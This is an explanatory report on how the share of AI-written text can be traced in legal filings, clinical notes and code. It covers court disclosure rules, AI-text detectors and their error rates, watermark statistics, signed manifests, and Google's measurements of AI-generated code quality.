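In Canada, the answer depends on who wrote first. Here the model wrote the text and the lawyers revised it, which looks like co-authorship. If the lawyers had written the first draft, then considered the model's suggested improvements and typed them in by hand, the notice would not require a declaration. Both routes could produce the same 25 words, so a court that doubted the lawyers' account could not settle the question from the filed brief.

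Page and line numbers, like line numbers in code, shift with earlier edits, so the lawyers can complete Soto's notice only after finishing the layout. By then Okafor may have to recall a paste from weeks earlier, and people are poor at remembering which parts of mixed work came from a person and which from an AI.

An easy remedy is to save a copy of the brief right after pasting in the model's text, name the model in the version's description and keep the chat. Comparing that copy with the final brief in Word would show which of the model's sentences were kept, changed or cut. Firms are introducing internal protocols to track AI use in research and drafting, according to the Canadian Bar Association's minutes of a May 2025 meeting with the court, *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025).

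As with clinical notes, none of these records would prove that anyone reviewed the paragraph, for example by checking the two-year limit against the statute.

### The challenge to Judge Wang's order

In *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, a plaintiff asked Wang to withdraw the reference to the standing order on AI. He argued that the order violated the First Amendment by compelling speech, denied due process and equal protection, encroached on work product and amounted to legislating from the bench. Wang rejected the request in April 2026. The passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) calls the arguments "without merit" and gives no further reasons.

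The blog, written mostly by law professors, gives its own reasons. Courts already require lawyers to state a brief's length and, if an outside group files it, who paid for it. They also restrict lawyers' speech in court far more than a government could restrict speech elsewhere. On this view, a required statement about AI is one more procedural certificate. The argument is persuasive on free speech, but it doesn't address work product. The ruling also has limited weight, because it came from the judge who wrote the order, and a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other judges.

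### Lawyers' confidential work

Work product is material prepared for a lawsuit, and US law generally lets a party withhold it from the other side. An opponent would learn a lot from a prompt such as "find the weakest point in our limitation argument", but much less from the fact that a lawyer used ChatGPT, so Wang's certification seems a minor intrusion. Rules like Kang's are more concerning because they lead a firm to build up a file of prompts that a judge could ask to see.

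Judges sometimes ask litigants how they used AI in a filing. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit ordered a litigant to identify the AI tools, prompts and outputs she had used to prepare her brief.

Opposing parties also ask about AI use, but courts sided against them in two cases. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, Anthropic sought undisclosed prompts and outputs from music publishers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was not persuaded that this material fell outside work-product protection, and cited earlier decisions that had treated such information as work product. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case in Michigan, the defendants demanded everything about the plaintiff's use of AI tools. The plaintiff, who was representing herself, replied that ChatGPT was a "drafting tool", according to *An Overview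 of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*. A magistrate judge refused the demand on 10 February 2026.

On the same day, Rakoff (2026) ruled the other way in a New York criminal case, *United States v. Heppner*, holding that neither work product nor attorney-client privilege protected a non-lawyer defendant's exchanges with an AI platform. Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product* (2026) attributes the result partly to his use of the consumer version of Claude, which potentially exposed his inputs and the replies to the company that runs it. A lawyer who keeps prompts to satisfy one judge therefore can't be sure that another will protect them. A firm's private tool is probably safer than a consumer account, although *Heppner* doesn't settle that for lawyers.

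Identifying AI-drafted passages can also help an opponent, even if no prompts are disclosed. Yeary describes disclosure and certification orders as "litigation tools" and advises lawyers to read the other side's certifications carefully. An opponent who learns that a model drafted paragraphs 20 to 30 will presumably check the citations in those paragraphs first. That may improve accuracy, but it gives lawyers a reason to interpret "drafted by AI" narrowly.

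### Whether existing duties are enough

In November 2023, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit proposed requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked all the generated text, including citations and legal analysis. According to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026), many lawyers commented that the rule was unnecessary because they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* notes that some lawyers thought the proposal didn't go far enough. The court dropped it in June 2024. Law360 also reports that an Illinois magistrate judge, Gabriel Fuentes, withdrew a standing order on AI after almost a year because he considered it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome.

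The existing duty comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis. The rule applies equally to a sentence from a model, a colleague or an old brief. But it exempts discovery motions, which concern the exchange of evidence before trial, as Judge Kang pointed out in *Hill v. Workday* (2025). He could still sanction a lawyer for a false citation in such a motion under the court's local rules and inherent authority, so the exemption hardly makes a disclosure rule necessary.

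A US magistrate judge writing for Thomson Reuters objects that disclosing AI use in briefs does nothing about deepfakes, which the judge considers a much bigger risk, and can make a filing seem more careful than it is. Legal scholars quoted by Law360 worry that disclosure orders discourage people without a lawyer from using AI. Paul Crampton, the chief justice of Canada's Federal Court, defends disclosure in National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*, saying that an opposing party who knows about the AI may check each citation instead of assuming that the case exists.

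Several recent rules focus on whether filings have been checked, not on whether a person or an AI model wrote them. Under a 2026 Florida rule, lawyers who sign a pleading are stating that they have verified its legal authorities (State Bar of Wisconsin, *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*). Connecticut's state judges require filers to independently verify any citations and evidence produced by generative AI (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*). From the start of 2027, lawyers and self-represented parties in the Tenth Circuit must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. Penalties include losing the affected issue or the whole appeal (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*).

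The October 2026 guide from New York's courts requires no disclosure, but lawyers must verify every citation and document that they did so, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026). A log of who opened each cited case, and when, is better evidence of review than a label on the paragraph, and it reveals little about strategy. But it wouldn't show which passages a model wrote.

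Courts are still issuing disclosure rules. Berger's order dates from April 2026, and WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026) reports a new requirement in Cherokee County, Georgia, that October. How much these rules have achieved is unclear. Henderson reports that the number of court cases with invented citations fell worldwide in 2026, according to a count by the data consultant Damien Charlotin. He credits better models and greater awareness, to which disclosure orders may have contributed.

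### How often lawyers disclose

The best figures on compliance come from Canada. The Federal Court received almost 28,000 filings in 2024, and Crampton told National Magazine that "only three or four" declared the use of AI. The bar association's minutes record four or five declarations by May 2025, although more than half of the attendees at a recent immigration law meeting had said they used AI.

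The two figures measure different things. Lawyers at the meeting may have used AI for research, to criticize their own drafts or for work that never reached a court, and the notice doesn't require them to declare any of those uses. But the gap is too large for those uses to explain all of it. Crampton suggested that filers either weren't using AI, didn't know about the notice or were deliberately ignoring it. Honest confusion is another possible explanation, since the minutes show that one member asked the court when the duty applies.

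At this rate, a court can infer almost nothing from a missing declaration. If half of the filings contained text that required a declaration, the lack of a declaration would lower the chance that a filing contains such text from 50% to 49.99%, by the same calculation as for kernel patches.

To reassure lawyers, the court promised in its 2024 notice that a declaration alone will not count against a party. Law360 Canada's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* reports that judges also appeared in a YouTube video about the duty, and the Federal Court's *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) links to a video on compliance. But the court can't prevent an opponent or a client from thinking less of a brief that a model helped to write.

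Wang requires a certification in every filing, whether or not the lawyers used AI, so a clerk can spot a missing one without knowing how they worked. Colorado lawyers were including such certifications before Wang's order. A 2024 brief by Citizens Project and other civic groups, in a case before another judge there, has a section headed "Certification regarding use of artificial intelligence". A lawyer who hides AI use under this kind of rule has to sign a false statement, which is riskier than leaving something out. No one seems to have measured how many of the certifications are true, and lawyers can easily come to attach the same sentence to every filing out of habit.

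Courts mostly discover undisclosed use by accident. In *Hill v. Workday*, Kang's order required disclosure, but the lawyer didn't mention that she had used an AI research tool from Westlaw. Kang began asking about AI only after finding a citation to a case that didn't exist. If the lawyer had caught and removed the citation, the court would probably never have learned that she had used the tool.

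## Inferring the model's part from the finished text

When a signed note, a filed brief or a pasted function has no log, draft or declaration to show how it was written, the text is the only evidence left. Detectors search it for statistical patterns typical of language models, such as overused words. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that, in the AI-edited texts it examined, "notably" was about 27 times as frequent as in human writing, "consequently" about 21 times and "additionally" about six times. Other detectors use a language model to measure how probable each word was, because models tend to pick words that another model would also rate as probable.

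A single word such as "notably" is very weak evidence that a model wrote the text, because people use it too. Detectors need many words to gather enough evidence, but a single sentence in a mixed document supplies only a few.

### From whole documents to single words

The simplest detectors are trained on examples labelled "human" or "AI" and return one score for a whole document. Training a detector to label parts of a document requires examples in which the origin of every part is known. Few writers record this, so researchers usually create the examples by asking a model to rewrite parts of human texts.

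In *HACo-Det*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase several runs of sentences in each text. They labelled each word in a paraphrase as AI-written unless it also appeared in the original passage. If a model turns "The trial lasted two years" into "The trial ran for two years", only "ran" and "for" get the AI label.

A sequence classifier trained on such data labels each token, which here means a word or a piece of one. Sai Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Text Using Sentence-Level Segmentation*, describe a typical design. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. Further layers convert the list into a score for each label. The last layer, called a conditional random field, chooses all the labels together by finding the sequence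 y with the highest total

score(y) = Σ ψ(yₜ) + Σ φ(yₜ, yₜ₊₁)

where ψ is the score for giving token t the label yₜ, and φ is a score for each pair of neighbouring labels. The second part can penalise a switch between human and AI.

Suppose three neighbouring words favour the AI label by 2, −0.5 and 2 points, and each switch between labels subtracts 1 point. Labelling all three words as AI scores 3.5. Labelling only the middle word as human avoids the loss of 0.5 but requires two switches, so it scores 2, and the classifier chooses AI for all three. The switching penalty keeps the labels from changing back and forth, but it also makes isolated edits easy to miss. In the earlier clinical example, "denies" is a single human word inside the model's sentence, and a classifier with these scores would label it as AI.

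Su and colleagues label each sentence by a majority vote of its word labels. Even if the classifier recognised "denies" as the clinician's word, the sentence would still be labelled as the model's because of the other nine words.

The proportion of words that a detector labels as AI-written gives an estimate of how much of a document a model wrote. With the best detector, this estimate was off by less than two percentage points, although the labels were much less reliable for identifying which words the model wrote. Presumably the words wrongly labelled as AI-written offset those wrongly labelled as human-written.

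### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar texts

Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are AI-written) with recall (the share of AI-written items that the detector flags). A perfect detector scores 1. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each class.

HACo-Det contains 11,200 news articles, stories, scientific papers and Wikipedia texts, averaging about 3,900 words each. Llama-3, Mixtral, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o rewrote an average of 36% of each text. Su and colleagues built the best detector by training the language model DeBERTa on this data. It had a macro-F1 of 0.83 for words and 0.97 for sentences. Methods based on predictability averaged 0.46 for words, barely better than the 0.43 for random guessing.

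DeBERTa did nearly as well on subjects and models missing from its training data, but those texts came from the same rewriting procedure as the training texts. It did poorly on another dataset whose creators had mixed human and AI text differently.

Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) argue in *EditLens* that labelling each word makes little sense when a model has revised a whole passage. Even if the model replaces every word in a paragraph with a synonym, the ideas are still the person's. EditLens instead estimates how much AI has edited the text as a whole.

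To build the training data for EditLens, Thai and colleagues collected human-written reviews, stories, news and educational articles from before 2022. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edited these texts or wrote new ones to match them. The team collected 303 editing instructions, ranging from fixing mistakes to complete rewrites. They converted each original and its edited version into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured the distance between the two lists. They trained EditLens to predict this distance from the edited version alone.

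Thai and colleagues used the score to sort texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated, with a macro-F1 of 0.90. This fell to 0.87 on business emails and 0.85 on text from Llama 3.3, neither of which was in the training data. Most of the team works for Pangram Labs, which sells a detector.

In *MixDetect*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller version of EditLens. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.88 on familiar subjects to 0.67 on business emails. Clinical notes and legal briefs probably differ from news articles at least as much as those emails do.

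MixDetect itself goes back to labelling words but makes two estimates for each one: whether a model changed it and, if so, by how much. For a whole text,

S = Q × M

where Q is the share of words that the model changed, M is the average size of those changes on a scale from 0 to 1, and S is the overall amount of AI editing. If a model changes half the words by 0.2 each, S is 0.1. Replacing a tenth of the words completely gives the same S, although the second edit is more likely to have added new content.

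Given one changed and one unchanged word, MixDetect gives the changed word the higher score 88.5% of the time. It also seems to react to AI editing specifically rather than to any revision. When people revised essays, the average S was 0.011, whereas AI-edited versions of the same essays averaged 0.594. But MixDetect can't mark deletions, such as a model removing "no" from "no chest pain", because a deleted word has no position in the finished text.

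EditLens and MixDetect learned mainly from human texts that a model had edited, whereas a model usually drafts clinical notes and a person then edits them. Both teams also tested their detectors on AI answers that human experts had edited. These edits should lower the detectors' scores. The EditLens score fell in 89% of cases, but the MixDetect score fell in only 67% to 70%, depending on its training data.

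*Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a classifier that sorts whole texts into four classes: human-written, lightly edited by AI, reorganised by AI and fully AI-generated. The source texts were 600 BBC articles, 599 five-sentence stories and the introductions of 204 computer science papers. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote each text at two levels, or continued it from a short opening. The classifier was more than 96% accurate on news and stories. On the paper introductions, it was 93% accurate with Claude's text but only 73% with GPT-4o's. When trained on news texts from one model and tested on the other's, it was 90% to 94% accurate.

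*Beyond the Final Actor*, by Li, Sheng and colleagues, also uses four classes, but defines them by who created the text and who edited it. This is closer to what an investigator needs, because a human's text polished by a model gets a different label from a model's text revised to sound human.

| Detector | Unit | Familiar data | Unseen subjects | Unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, DeBERTa | Word | 0.83 | 0.78–0.83 | 0.77–0.85 |
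| Su and colleagues, DeBERTa | Sentence | 0.97 | 0.90–0.96 | 0.93–0.98 |
| Thai and colleagues, best version | Document, three classes | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Smaller EditLens, tested by Bao and colleagues | Document, three classes | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Bao and colleagues, MixDetect trained on all classes | Document, three classes | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Document, four classes | 0.73–0.997 | – | 0.90–0.94 (news) |

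All figures in the table are macro-F1 scores. They are not a ranking, because the tasks and texts differ.

### Prompted texts and real collaboration

Researchers made most of these test texts by prompting a model to rewrite or continue something, often in a single pass. Real writers alternate between writing and using the model. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, recorded 99 people writing essays and scientific texts in an editor with a built-in model. Writers could ask the model to continue the text or revise a selected passage, and the editor logged every change, much like the records that coding tools keep while code is being written.

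The dataset has 362 texts, 95 of them written without AI. On average, a text had 459 words, about half of its tokens came from a model, and authorship switched 23 times. In the older datasets that Dycke and colleagues examined, the average number of switches ranged from fewer than 3 to 50.

Dycke and colleagues then tested ten detectors, counting a sentence as AI-written if at least half of its tokens came from a model. GPTZero, a commercial detector, had an F1 of 0.87 but wrongly flagged 18% of the human-written sentences. Pangram had an F1 of 0.85 and wrongly flagged 34%. The eight freely available detectors wrongly flagged at least 89%, which makes them useless for this task.

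These error rates somewhat overstate how often GPTZero is wrong. It gives no verdict on some sentences, and the study counts those as mistakes. A sentence that counts as human can also be almost half AI-written, so flagging it is sometimes reasonable.

The study also tested detectors under a rule that allows AI only for polishing language. When the detectors had to find sentences that came from forbidden requests, the F1 scores of GPTZero and Pangram fell to about 0.25. This isn't surprising, because the finished sentence doesn't contain the request. The result matters for rules like the one at Canada's Federal Court, where a lawyer's duty to declare AI use depends on what the AI was used for.

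Detector tests are also weak because the human and AI texts often differ in more than authorship. For example, the human texts may come from websites and keep their formatting, while the AI texts come straight from a model and have none. A detector can then score well by recognising the formatting. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reviewed 73 papers and found none that separately measured how such differences affect the score when the origin stays the same.

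A detector's label for a sentence can also depend on the surrounding text. In small trials reported in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (Las Vergnas, 2026), Pangram put unchanged sentences into different categories in different versions of a text. There were too few trials to estimate an error rate, but the results are a reason not to rely on the label of any one sentence.

Better detectors would not solve every problem, because a finished text does not directly show how it was produced (*Who Wrote This?*, 2026).

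### How many flags are false

The value of a flag also depends on how much of the document a model wrote. Suppose someone runs a detector on documents of 200 sentences each, and it flags 80% of model-written sentences and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones.

| AI sentences | Human sentences | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 160 | 32 | 8 | 80% |
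| 5 | 195 | 4 | About 10 | 29% |
| 180 | 20 | 144 | 1 | 99% |

With the same detector, four out of five flags are correct when a document has 40 AI sentences, but most are wrong when it has only 5. A law firm that checks a mostly human-written brief would therefore question its lawyers about more of their own sentences than the model's. At GPTZero's false-positive rate of 18%, that brief would have about 35 false flags.

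The last row has roughly the proportions of a note from an ambient scribe, since physicians at UC Davis typically changed about 9% of the words. Here a flag is almost always correct but adds little, because the model wrote most of the note. But a colleague who assumed the clinician wrote the 55 sentences the detector left unflagged would be wrong about 36 of them.

### Medical text and human readers

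For *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* (2025), Cheng, Lin and colleagues took the introductions of 30 articles from two healthcare simulation journals and had ChatGPT produce four other versions of each. Three free detectors estimated the percentage of AI-written text.

| Version | ZeroGPT | Phrasly | Grammarly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human original | 6.5 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
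| Lightly edited by AI | 20.2 | 24.8 | 3.0 |
| Heavily edited by AI | 43.1 | 45.1 | 11.5 |
| AI text from a person's main points | 89.9 | 85.6 | 62.5 |
| AI text from the title alone | 92.5 | 92.4 | 50.0 |

The detectors' average scores mostly rise with AI involvement, but they are a poor guide to how much of a text AI wrote. For the light edit, the researchers asked ChatGPT only to check spelling and punctuation, yet two of the detectors put the AI content at 20% or more. For the heavily edited versions, Grammarly's figure was about a quarter of the others'. A hospital that set a 30% limit would reach different decisions depending on which detector it used.

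Five researchers and educators from the same field also tried to sort the introductions into the five categories. They were right 19% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. When the text was entirely human-written, they called it entirely AI-generated in 13 of 30 ratings and entirely human-written in five.

In *The detectability paradox*, medical experts scored 60% and a classifier scored 98%. The experts were four physicians and five medical students, who judged 100 reports in English and French. A model called Phi-4 had written half of the reports, using facts that software extracted from human originals.

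The classifier scored 98% at telling human reports from Phi-4's, but it had trained on other reports by Phi-4, so the result doesn't show how well it would recognise a different model. Each report was written entirely by a human or entirely by AI, so the test didn't cover reports that mix the two. The human reports came from published case reports and edited transcriptions, which are more polished than everyday hospital notes.

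Neither study tested AI-drafted notes that a clinician had edited. Cho and colleagues compared pairs of draft and final text at UC Irvine, and those pairs would be a good basis for such a test. There seems to be no comparable test for legal drafts.

People also find it hard to tell where a model takes over from a human writer. Sai Teja and colleagues cite an experiment in which each text had one such switch, and participants located it correctly in 23.4% of cases. Practice may help, though. Thai and colleagues cite research in which people who often used ChatGPT for writing recognised AI text accurately. The raters in the medical study had no training in recognising AI text, so their score may be a poor guide to how well a clinician who reads AI drafts every day would do.

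### Detectors for code

Code gives a detector fewer stylistic clues than prose does. The programming language fixes much of the syntax, a project's conventions determine many of the names, and a formatter can remove differences in layout. Two programmers, or a programmer and a model, may write the same short function.

*An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* (Suh et al., 2024) found that existing detectors performed poorly and didn't generalise well enough for practical use. The best classifier built for the study had an F1 score of 0.83.

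Models have changed substantially since then, and a detector trained only on older ones may miss code from newer ones. *AICD Bench* (2026) provides a much broader test, with two million samples from 77 models in nine programming languages. It also addresses a flaw in earlier evaluations, which often covered only a few models and languages, such as Python, Java and C++, and tested detectors on data similar to their training data. Such tests overestimate how well detectors work in real use, where they encounter new models, languages and types of project.

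Even a good code detector would help little in tracing an error. In the invoice function described earlier, the developer changed a 0 to a 1, and no detector could identify who typed that one character.

### Watermarks

A watermark doesn't depend on a model's natural style, because the model's operator adds the signal deliberately. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known design in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model chooses each token, software divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. The division looks random but depends on a secret key and the preceding token. The software then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Someone with the key can later repeat the divisions and count the green tokens in a text. The test is

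z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens checked, G is the number of green ones and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green at each step. In unmarked text, about γT tokens should be green by chance. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation around that number. So z measures how many standard deviations the count is above what chance would give. A common threshold is 4, which an unmarked text exceeds about once in 30,000 tests.

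Suppose a model wrote a 200-token passage, half of the vocabulary is green at each step, and 150 of the 200 tokens are green. Then z = (150 − 100) / √50, or about 7.1, and the watermark is obvious. But if a person pastes this passage into a document with 800 unmarked tokens, about 400 of those will be green by chance. For the whole document, z = (550 − 500) / √250, or about 3.2, which is below the threshold.

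| Text checked | T | G | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked passage alone | 200 | 150 | 7.1 |
| Whole document with 800 unmarked tokens | 1,000 | 550 | 3.2 |
| Marked passage after someone rewrites half of it | 200 | 125 | 3.5 |
| Marked code with 140 tokens that the model had no real choice about | 200 | 115 | 2.1 |
| The other 60 tokens of that code | 60 | 45 | 3.9 |

Software can find the marked passage by checking many shorter stretches of the document. In a 1,000-token document, a 200-token window has 801 possible positions, one of which contains exactly the marked passage. More checks create more chances for a false alarm. With 801 windows and a z threshold of 4, an unmarked document has up to a 2.5% chance of producing at least one. The passage's length is also unknown in advance, and the document contains about half a million possible stretches. The software therefore needs a stricter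 threshold, though a z of 7.1 would still exceed it.

The search may wrongly include or exclude a sentence at either end of the passage, because a window that starts 20 tokens too late still has a z-score of about 6.4.

Single sentences are usually too short to reach a z of 4. When half of the vocabulary is green and every token in a stretch is green, z equals the square root of the number of tokens, so even a perfectly marked stretch needs 16 tokens to reach 4. The clinical sentence about chest pain has ten words and a full stop. If each counts as one token, its highest possible z is about 3.3.

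Ordinary editing weakens the signal. If a clinician rewrites half of the 200-token passage, about half of the new tokens will be green by chance, and z falls to about 3.5. The real drop is usually larger, because changing one token also changes the green list for the next. A one-word edit has almost no effect, so the test would still identify the passage with "denies" as the model's.

Code is hard to watermark because the model often has only one sensible next token. After "for item in items" in Python, a colon almost has to follow, whether it is green or not. If the model has no choice for 140 of 200 tokens, about 70 of those will be green by chance. If 45 of the other 60 are green, z is only 2.1. One remedy is to mark and count only the tokens where the model had a choice. This raises z to 3.9 in the example, but the software later has to work out which tokens those were.

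Watermarking may make medical text less accurate. A watermark may favour a green word over a red one that the model slightly preferred, and the two may differ in clinical meaning. Hastuti and colleagues, in *Factuality Beyond Coherence* (2025), found that current watermarking methods substantially reduced the factual accuracy of medical text. A hospital would want this effect tested on its own scribe before accepting a watermark, since an inaccurate note does more harm than one of unknown origin.

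A missing watermark is weak evidence of who wrote a text. Google has used watermarking in its Gemini models since 2024, but many models have no watermark, and checking for one usually requires the operator's key or detection service. A lawyer's brief could contain text from three models, only one of which adds a watermark.

### Signed manifests

A manifest is a signed statement about a file's origin. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations that designed it mainly for images and video. The manifest can list the tool that created the content and the changes later tools made, and it includes a hash of the content.

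A reader who has a valid signature from a vendor doesn't have to guess from style whether the vendor's tool produced the text. But a manifest is easily separated from the text. A law firm could include one in the PDF of a brief, but pasted text loses its manifest, just as it loses tags. A tool can also encode the manifest as invisible characters in the text, but many programs drop unusual characters from pasted text.

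If the clinician changes "reports" to "denies", the hash no longer matches, and the record system would have to sign a new manifest that describes the edit and refers to the previous manifest. If every program did this, the manifests would preserve the order of events, but a single program that doesn't support them would break the chain. As with signed statements about commits, the signature can't correct an entry that was false from the start.

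### What EU rules require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide text-generating AI systems to mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-generated, as far as this is technically feasible. The duty began to apply in August 2026, with extra time for systems already on the market. AI that assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's text or its meaning is exempt. A spelling correction would normally be exempt, but an ambient scribe would not, because it writes new text.

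Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. This duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. It also doesn't cover most clinical notes, legal drafts and private code, because they aren't published to inform the public.

Neither duty requires a record of which sentences a model wrote or what a person later changed. A provider could comply with both, and a colleague reading the signed note would still not know whether a model or a person wrote "denies".

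## Measuring how much the model wrote and how good it is

A company that logs what its coding tools do can count the model's output without a detector. Several companies publish the result as a single figure, such as "AI writes 70% of our code". Its meaning depends on the stage at which the company counts, because programmers discard or rewrite much of what a model produces.

### One change, five percentages

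Suppose a coding assistant offers a programmer ten suggestions. The programmer accepts three of them, which add 42 lines, and types another 18 lines by hand. After running the tests, the programmer deletes 15 of the model's lines and commits the rest with a trailer that names the assistant. Over the next six months, colleagues delete another 15 of the model's lines and none of the programmer's. To keep the arithmetic simple, every line is 30 bytes long.

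| Measure | Model | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| Bytes entered | 1,260 | 1,800 | 70% |
| Lines committed | 27 | 45 | 60% |
| Lines left after six months | 12 | 30 | 40% |
| Commits labelled as AI-assisted | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The acceptance rate can be low even when the model writes most of the code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) cites industrial studies with acceptance rates of about 22% to 30%, and another study in which developers kept 52% of suggestions after reviewing them. The measure also makes little sense for an agent that writes files directly, because there is no suggestion to accept.

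Counting the bytes entered gives the model credit for code that nobody kept. Counting committed lines avoids this but requires a rule for lines that both the model and the programmer worked on. The model's share of the remaining lines describes the code that a team has to maintain today. It is easy to confuse with the share of the model's own lines that survived, which in this example is 12 of 27, or 44%. Clinics have to make similar choices when they report how much of an AI draft physicians changed.

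### How Google counts

In an August 2026 study, Tran and colleagues used the byte-level logs described earlier to examine 3.52 million changes to Google's code from April 2025 to April 2026, in all languages with such logs. A change is a set of edits submitted together, much like a pull request.

The model's share of code submitted at Google, counting only code with known origin, rose from 28.99% in April 2025 to 68.62% in March 2026. For C++, which Google uses where speed matters, it rose from 28.56% to 62.80%. The share of whole C++ changes that were mostly AI-generated rose from 27.65% to 59.69%. These figures cover only newly submitted code, and most of Google's existing code may well be older than the logs, which began in March 2025.

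Google's "AI-generated" category includes completions, chat answers and agents' work, as well as automated refactoring and "smart pasting", which adapts pasted code to its surroundings. Some of the bytes credited to a model may therefore be code that a person wrote and a tool moved or adjusted.

The phrase "known origin" also narrows the claim. The study leaves out the output of code generators, code from outside vendors and areas of the codebase that bypass the standard checks. The AI share also excludes any bytes without an informative record of origin, although Tran and colleagues never define "informative" precisely. If k is the fraction of bytes with a known origin and s is the model's share of those, then

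k × s ≤ model's share of all bytes ≤ k × s + (1 − k)

For example, if a fifth of the bytes had no known origin and the model wrote 70% of the rest, its share of the total would be between 56% and 76%. The lower figure applies if people wrote all the unknown bytes, and the higher one if the model did.

### How mixed lines count

Tran and colleagues compared quality using static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it and warns of likely problems. They analyzed 10.46 million lines of C++ whose origin was known.

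The study splits each warning according to the AI share of its lines:

model's warnings = Σ AIShare(w)

people's warnings = Σ (1 − AIShare(w))

where w runs over all the warnings. A warning on a line that is 25% the model's adds a quarter of a warning to the model's total and three quarters to the people's total. The study then compares the two as rates per thousand lines of code. A ratio of 1.2 means that AI-generated code had 20% more warnings for its size than human-written code.

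This method avoids forcing a mixed line into one category, but it doesn't identify who caused a problem in that line. In the earlier invoice function, the programmer introduced a one-character bug, yet the model is still credited with about 97% of the line's 29 characters. If a checker flagged that line, nearly the whole warning would count against the model. Similarly, when a model makes a small, harmful edit to a person's line, most of the warning can count against the person. These errors may partly cancel out across millions of lines, but that isn't guaranteed.

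### What was different about the model's C++

AI-generated code had more warnings than human-written code in some areas and fewer in others.

| Type of warning | AI rate ÷ human rate |
|---|---|
| Efficiency and resource use | 1.23 |
| Maintainability and readability | 1.08 |
| Modernity and outdated interfaces | 1.04 |
| Correctness and safety | 0.94 |
| Policy, portability and fit with the environment | 0.92 |

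Two narrower categories account for 82% of the excess warnings. The first is "interface and coupling burden", where the AI rate was 15% higher. Almost all of these warnings concern header files, which list what one part of a C++ program makes available to other parts. The model more often included the wrong headers or put definitions in header files when they belonged elsewhere. The second is "copy and allocation overhead", where the AI rate was 39% higher. About half of these warnings were for code that copies data when it could pass the original.

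Some large ratios matter less because they compare rare warnings. AI-generated code had more than three times as many warnings about inefficient input, output and formatting, but these made up only 0.4% of efficiency warnings.

The model also wrote about twice as many loops and called shared libraries less often. The paper gives the reduction in library calls as 30% to 40% in its text, but the ratio of about 0.4 in its table implies 60%. The model tended to write out steps that Google's programmers would leave to an existing, optimised function. Tran and colleagues suggest that it lacked knowledge of the company's own code.

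Static analysis finds only problems that a checker can recognise in a few lines, so it would miss a well-written function that does the wrong thing. It also has no close equivalent for clinical notes or legal briefs. Nobody seems to have used such detailed records of origin to compare the quality of human and AI passages in signed notes or filed briefs.

### Review and reliability

AI-generated C++ changes needed more work from reviewers.

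| Outcome | AI ÷ human |
|---|---|
| Comments that the programmer must resolve before submission | 1.92 |
| All comments | 1.39 |
| Rounds of review | 1.24 |
| Time to merge | 1.19 |
| Attempts to submit | 1.07 |
| Build failures | About 1.3 |
| Changes later reverted | About 0.9 |

These ratios are not adjusted for the size of the change, and AI-generated changes were much larger. The median AI-generated change was 89 lines, compared with 33 for human-written changes, and AI-generated changes contained a higher proportion of new code. They were about 2.7 times as long but received only 1.39 times as many comments, which is roughly half as many per line. This estimate is rough because it divides a ratio of comments by a ratio of medians, but it shows that reviewers may have found more to object to simply because they had more to read. Size is a weaker explanation for the excess of blocking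 comments, which suggests that a larger proportion of the objections were serious.

AI-generated changes had more build failures, meaning that the code did not compile or failed an automatic step before submission, but reviewers and programmers reverted them slightly less often afterwards. The checks may have caught most serious mistakes. Alternatively, programmers may have given the model safer tasks, or its problems may have been too minor to justify undoing a change.

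Tran and colleagues found no clear correlation between whether inefficient code survived review and the review's length or number of rounds.

### Compute use and the question of cause

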